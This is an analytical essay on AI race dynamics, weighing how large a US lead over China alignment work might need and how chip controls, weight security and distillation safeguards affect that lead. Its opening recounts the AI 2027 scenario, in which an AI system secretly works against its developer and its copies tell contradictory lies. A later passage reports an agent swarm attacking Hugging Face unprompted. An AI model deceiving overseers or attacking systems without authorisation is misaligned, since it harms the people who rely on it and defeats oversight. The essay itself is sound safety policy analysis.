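In the autumn of that year, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its newest AI system is secretly working against it. The leading Chinese developer is two months behind. An oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain first stops the system's half a million copies from sharing their thoughts directly, then brings in several dozen outside researchers, who catch the copies telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts the system down. Its replacement is safer but speeds up AI research only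 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for the old system.

This takes about a month, and by November the Chinese company is catching up. To protect the lead, the US President shuts down the projects of five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power. Even in the hopeful version of the story, a two-month lead is not enough without drastic government help. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say they wouldn't recommend this branch as a plan.

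Amodei asks for more time, writing in September 2026 that "even an extra year or two", used for alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He considers this urgent partly because that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents, without being asked to, attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

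Amodei wants the extra time to come from a coordinated slowdown, first among companies in democracies and then worldwide. If American companies alone slowed down by a year, China would overtake them, because their present lead is about seven months. The Indian Express reports that Amodei insists on avoiding this, and that he supports chip controls, protection against model theft and measures against distillation. Cutting off all rented chips and all answers from American models would probably add three to five months to the lead, which would barely cover the first year of a slowdown.

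Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks a year or two is far too short. In his view, nobody is close to knowing with confidence how to align a superintelligence (an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task), even with AI systems helping, and making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He notes that the American lead is "nowhere near that long", so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that his group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040.

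Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how hard alignment is, and neither can prove his case. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland's "many years" is also a judgement, but planning for the longer figure seems wiser when a mistake could be irreversible.

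### The same three months at different speeds

A three-month lead doesn't change much at today's pace. If training compute grows 5x a year and training methods become 3x more efficient each year, effective compute roughly doubles in three months. Over the same period, the frontier rises by about 3.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

If AI systems did most AI research and methods improved ten times as fast, while compute kept growing fivefold a year, effective compute would grow about 23-fold in three months, or between four and five doublings. If methods improved 25 times as fast as normal, as they do for the leading company in *AI 2027* in August 2027, effective compute would double more than ten times. A company three months ahead would then have far more capable systems than its rivals, and a three-month pause would give its staff time to examine a system they might otherwise have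 replaced several times.

A policy that delays a follower by three months today might delay it by much less if AI methods start improving faster. By the lag formula, halving a follower's computing power sets it back three months at the normal rate of progress. If methods improved ten times as fast and reached the follower immediately, the delay would be only about 20 days, because better methods would make up for the missing chips sooner.

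The table compares the lead that safety might need with the delays from each policy. In the slow takeoff, methods keep improving at roughly today's rate, while in the fast one they improve ten times as fast. The leads needed are rough judgements informed by the proposals above.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Lead needed if alignment is easy | Little or none | 1 to 3 months |
| Lead needed if alignment is moderately hard | 3 to 12 months | 1 to 3 years |
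| Lead needed if alignment is very hard | Several years | 10 years or more |
| Delay from chip controls | 1 to 3 months | 1 to 3 weeks if methods spread at once, several months or more if they stay secret |
| Delay from distillation safeguards | Under 1 month so far, 1 to 3 if they blocked everything | Almost none if the leader keeps its best models private |
| Delay from weight security | Up to about 7 months, if it stops a theft | Up to the whole lead, if it stops a theft |

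Alignment counts as easy here if ordinary training and testing catch most problems. It is moderately hard if developers need new methods but can tell whether those methods work, and very hard if an AI system can fool every test they have. A slow takeoff requires a shorter lead because it gives researchers more time between one dangerous ability and the next, whoever is ahead.

Extra months matter most when the lead is already almost long enough. That might be true of the present lead over China if alignment is moderately hard and takeoff is slow, and another month or two could then be enough. Extra time could also matter if alignment is easy but takeoff is fast, because the leader might need only a few more weeks of testing. If alignment is very hard, none of these policies adds nearly enough time.

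Weight security looks better in a fast takeoff than chip export controls or anti-distillation rules do, because someone who stole a model that could do AI research could use it to do the work of a research staff, as fast as the available chips allowed.

### Could an advantage in chips compound?

The wide range for chip controls in a fast takeoff reflects a disagreement about where new methods come from. Today, people discover most of them, and many spread to followers within months, so a follower with a fifth of the leader's chips stays a fairly constant distance behind.

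Once AI systems can do AI research, a company with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. It finds better methods and uses them to build better AI researchers, which speeds up its research further. A company with fewer chips goes through the same steps more slowly, so the leader's advantage could grow even if the ratio of chips between the two stays constant.

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the leader takes T months to get from AI systems that can do AI research to some far more capable system. A follower with 1/R of the leader's chips makes the same discoveries by itself, which takes T × R^b months. The exponent b measures how strongly the speed of research depends on computing power. If b is 0, chips make no difference. If b is 1, half the chips means half the speed. A follower that starts with a lag of L₀ months finishes with a lag of

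**L = L₀ + T(R^b − 1)**

If the starting lag is seven months, the leader's takeoff lasts six months and b = 0.5, a follower with a fifth of the leader's chips ends up 14 months behind. If chip controls had cut its share to a tenth, it would end up 20 months behind. Halving the follower's chips therefore adds almost six months to its lag during the takeoff, about twice as much as it would at ordinary speed. If b is 1, the halving adds 30 months. Nobody has measured b for AI systems that do most of the research, so these figures only show how much the delay depends on b.

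*AI 2027* describes a similar scenario with different numbers. In August 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power and all of China has 10%. China is only two months behind, but its AI systems speed up research on methods 10-fold, while OpenBrain's speed it up 25-fold. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect the gap to grow.

*AI 2027* accounts for the time AI researchers would spend waiting for experiments, which leads some people to doubt that takeoff could be so fast. In its scenario, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of an AI system in September 2027, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human, but they speed up progress on methods only about 50-fold because there aren't enough chips for the experiments. This bottleneck does little to help the follower, because a company with fewer chips is held up even more. If the bottleneck makes the whole takeoff longer, the lag also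 has more time to grow.

Diminishing returns are a better reason to expect the lead to be temporary. If AI sped up research on methods 100-fold, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 would at first halve every three or four days. *AI 2027* suggests the cost might halve only five to ten times before progress levelled off. After that, the follower would keep improving towards the same limit, and the gap in ability would shrink. The leader would have had a period of great superiority, about as long as the follower's lag, in which to do something useful.

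Leaks are the most serious problem for the compounding argument. The model assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. If the follower gets every new method within three months, through spies, departing staff or published papers, its methods are never more than three months behind, no matter how many chips the leader has. In *AI 2027*, China steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's models, and a spy passes on the designs of later ones. A growing lead would therefore require very good secrecy as well as more chips, and chip controls help only with the chips.

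By the end of 2026 nobody had shown that such a loop could sustain itself. In the November essay that Lifland quotes, Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its own successors without human intervention, but might be able to soon. In September he had written that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. He is in a good position to see this. Epoch AI's index shows an average gain of 14 points a year since September 2024, but a two-year average can't confirm or rule out a speed-up in the last few months.

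The Chinese lag is more direct evidence about compounding. Since early 2025 it has ranged from about four to nine months on broad tests, with no clear trend. It should be growing steadily if the American companies' extra chips were already giving them much faster AI researchers. The lack of a trend fits Amodei's claim that today's systems speed up human researchers but don't replace them.

### American rivals and the temptation to go faster

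A lead over China doesn't protect an American company from its American rivals. Fortune (2026) reported in July that people inside the leading companies wanted the government to step in, because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less cautious rivals. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as calling the idea of racing ahead at all costs "absurd" given the stakes.

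The best reply is that the government could use a national lead to slow all the American companies down together and have outside inspectors check that they comply. Amodei has promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has agreed that the industry should pace itself. But Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support. That support looks doubtful, since Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

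A leader may also use its lead to go faster. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that governments and companies cite the race with China as a reason to remove safety rules, on the theory that each month gained outweighs any risk that oversight could prevent. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, says the theory fails because leads don't last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Percentages like these are a poor measure of a lead, and the lag in months has not disappeared. But his argument doesn't depend on it disappearing, because a seven-month lead is still a weak reason to give up safety rules for good.

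Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Anthropic has now agreed to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Delaying a single pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would gain only two or three days.

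Delays of this size use up very little of the American lead over China, so companies' reluctance to slow down currently limits safety work more than the length of the lead does. A longer lead will do little good until someone is willing to use the existing one for safety work.

### Controls, cooperation and risk

A joint slowdown would need China's cooperation, and chip controls may make China less willing to give it. Amodei wants the United States to work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Alberto reports that Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook", and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI with technological barriers. Chinese officials have an interest in saying this, but their suspicion is understandable, because a proposal for everyone to slow down looks less neutral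 when it comes with measures that slow only one side.

Some talks have taken place despite the controls. Amodei praises the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. However, a hotline is a much smaller measure than a joint slowdown, and these steps came before the November 2026 rule on rented chips.

Supporters can also argue that controls give Washington a bargaining tool, since it could offer to allow sales of better chips in return for limits on training that inspectors could verify. Chatham House doubts that chips are a good bargaining tool, citing how often American policy has changed. An offer to relax controls is worth little if the next administration may reimpose them. Beijing has also turned down H20 and H200 chips that Washington was willing to let it buy, so it may value access less than American negotiators assume. It might value Nvidia's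 newest chips more, but Washington least wants to sell those.

Chips could still help with checking an agreement, because they are easier to count than ideas. Chatham House mentions the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would make companies verify that AI chips stay where they are allowed to be. Chatham House also suggests limiting the compute used for powerful models and checking who uses them through the cloud. Inspectors could use the same tools to verify a slowdown, but poorly enforced controls make this harder because nobody has a reliable record of where the smuggled chips are.

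A government facing permanent defeat might also gamble by skipping safety tests, trying harder to steal weights or using force. In *AI 2027*, Chinese hawks respond to the growing gap by urging action against Taiwan, which makes most American AI chips, while American officials draw up plans to attack Chinese data centres. This is only a scenario, but its reasoning is plausible, since a country has less to lose by acting if it expects to lose everything by waiting.

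A delay of one to three months is unlikely to provoke anything so extreme, but a lead that grows every month might. The long leads that would help safety most are also the most likely to frighten a rival. Fear can also push a rival towards a deal. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the Chinese government wants an arms-control treaty because it is afraid of losing, but the Americans turn it down.

Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a deal. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down. This order makes sense if alignment takes many years. However, China would keep catching up during the talks, and a seven-month lead would not last through a long negotiation.

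### Whether superintelligence is near

In January 2026 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the right chip policy depends largely on whether AI keeps accelerating towards superintelligence or levels off for a long time. If superintelligence is achievable, they expect it to be hard to imitate quickly. If China is also racing towards it, they would tighten controls on every part of the chip supply chain as far as the government can enforce them.

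Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) addresses the same question but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argued that progress from making models larger seemed to have stalled and that the big language models were becoming hard to tell apart. If so, strict controls would give the United States no decisive advantage and would only shut American companies out of the top end of the world's largest chip market, leaving it to Chinese competitors.

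The claim about a wall now looks wrong, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought jumps in hacking ability just two months later. Those jumps remove the main reason Brookings gave for thinking superintelligence is far away, though they don't show that it is near. A policy can also be worthwhile without superintelligence. A few months' delay before anyone can download a model with dangerous hacking skills has some value even if progress stops soon afterwards.

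Sullivan and Feldman's conclusion also depends on timing more than their question suggests. If superintelligence arrives in 2027, tighter chip controls will have had little effect, because Chinese companies can keep using the chips they already have. Weight security would matter more, since it protects whatever lead exists then. If superintelligence is 20 years away, China may have built a strong chip industry of its own by then. The case for strict chip controls is strongest in between, after a chip shortage has built up for several years but before Chinese factories can make up for it.
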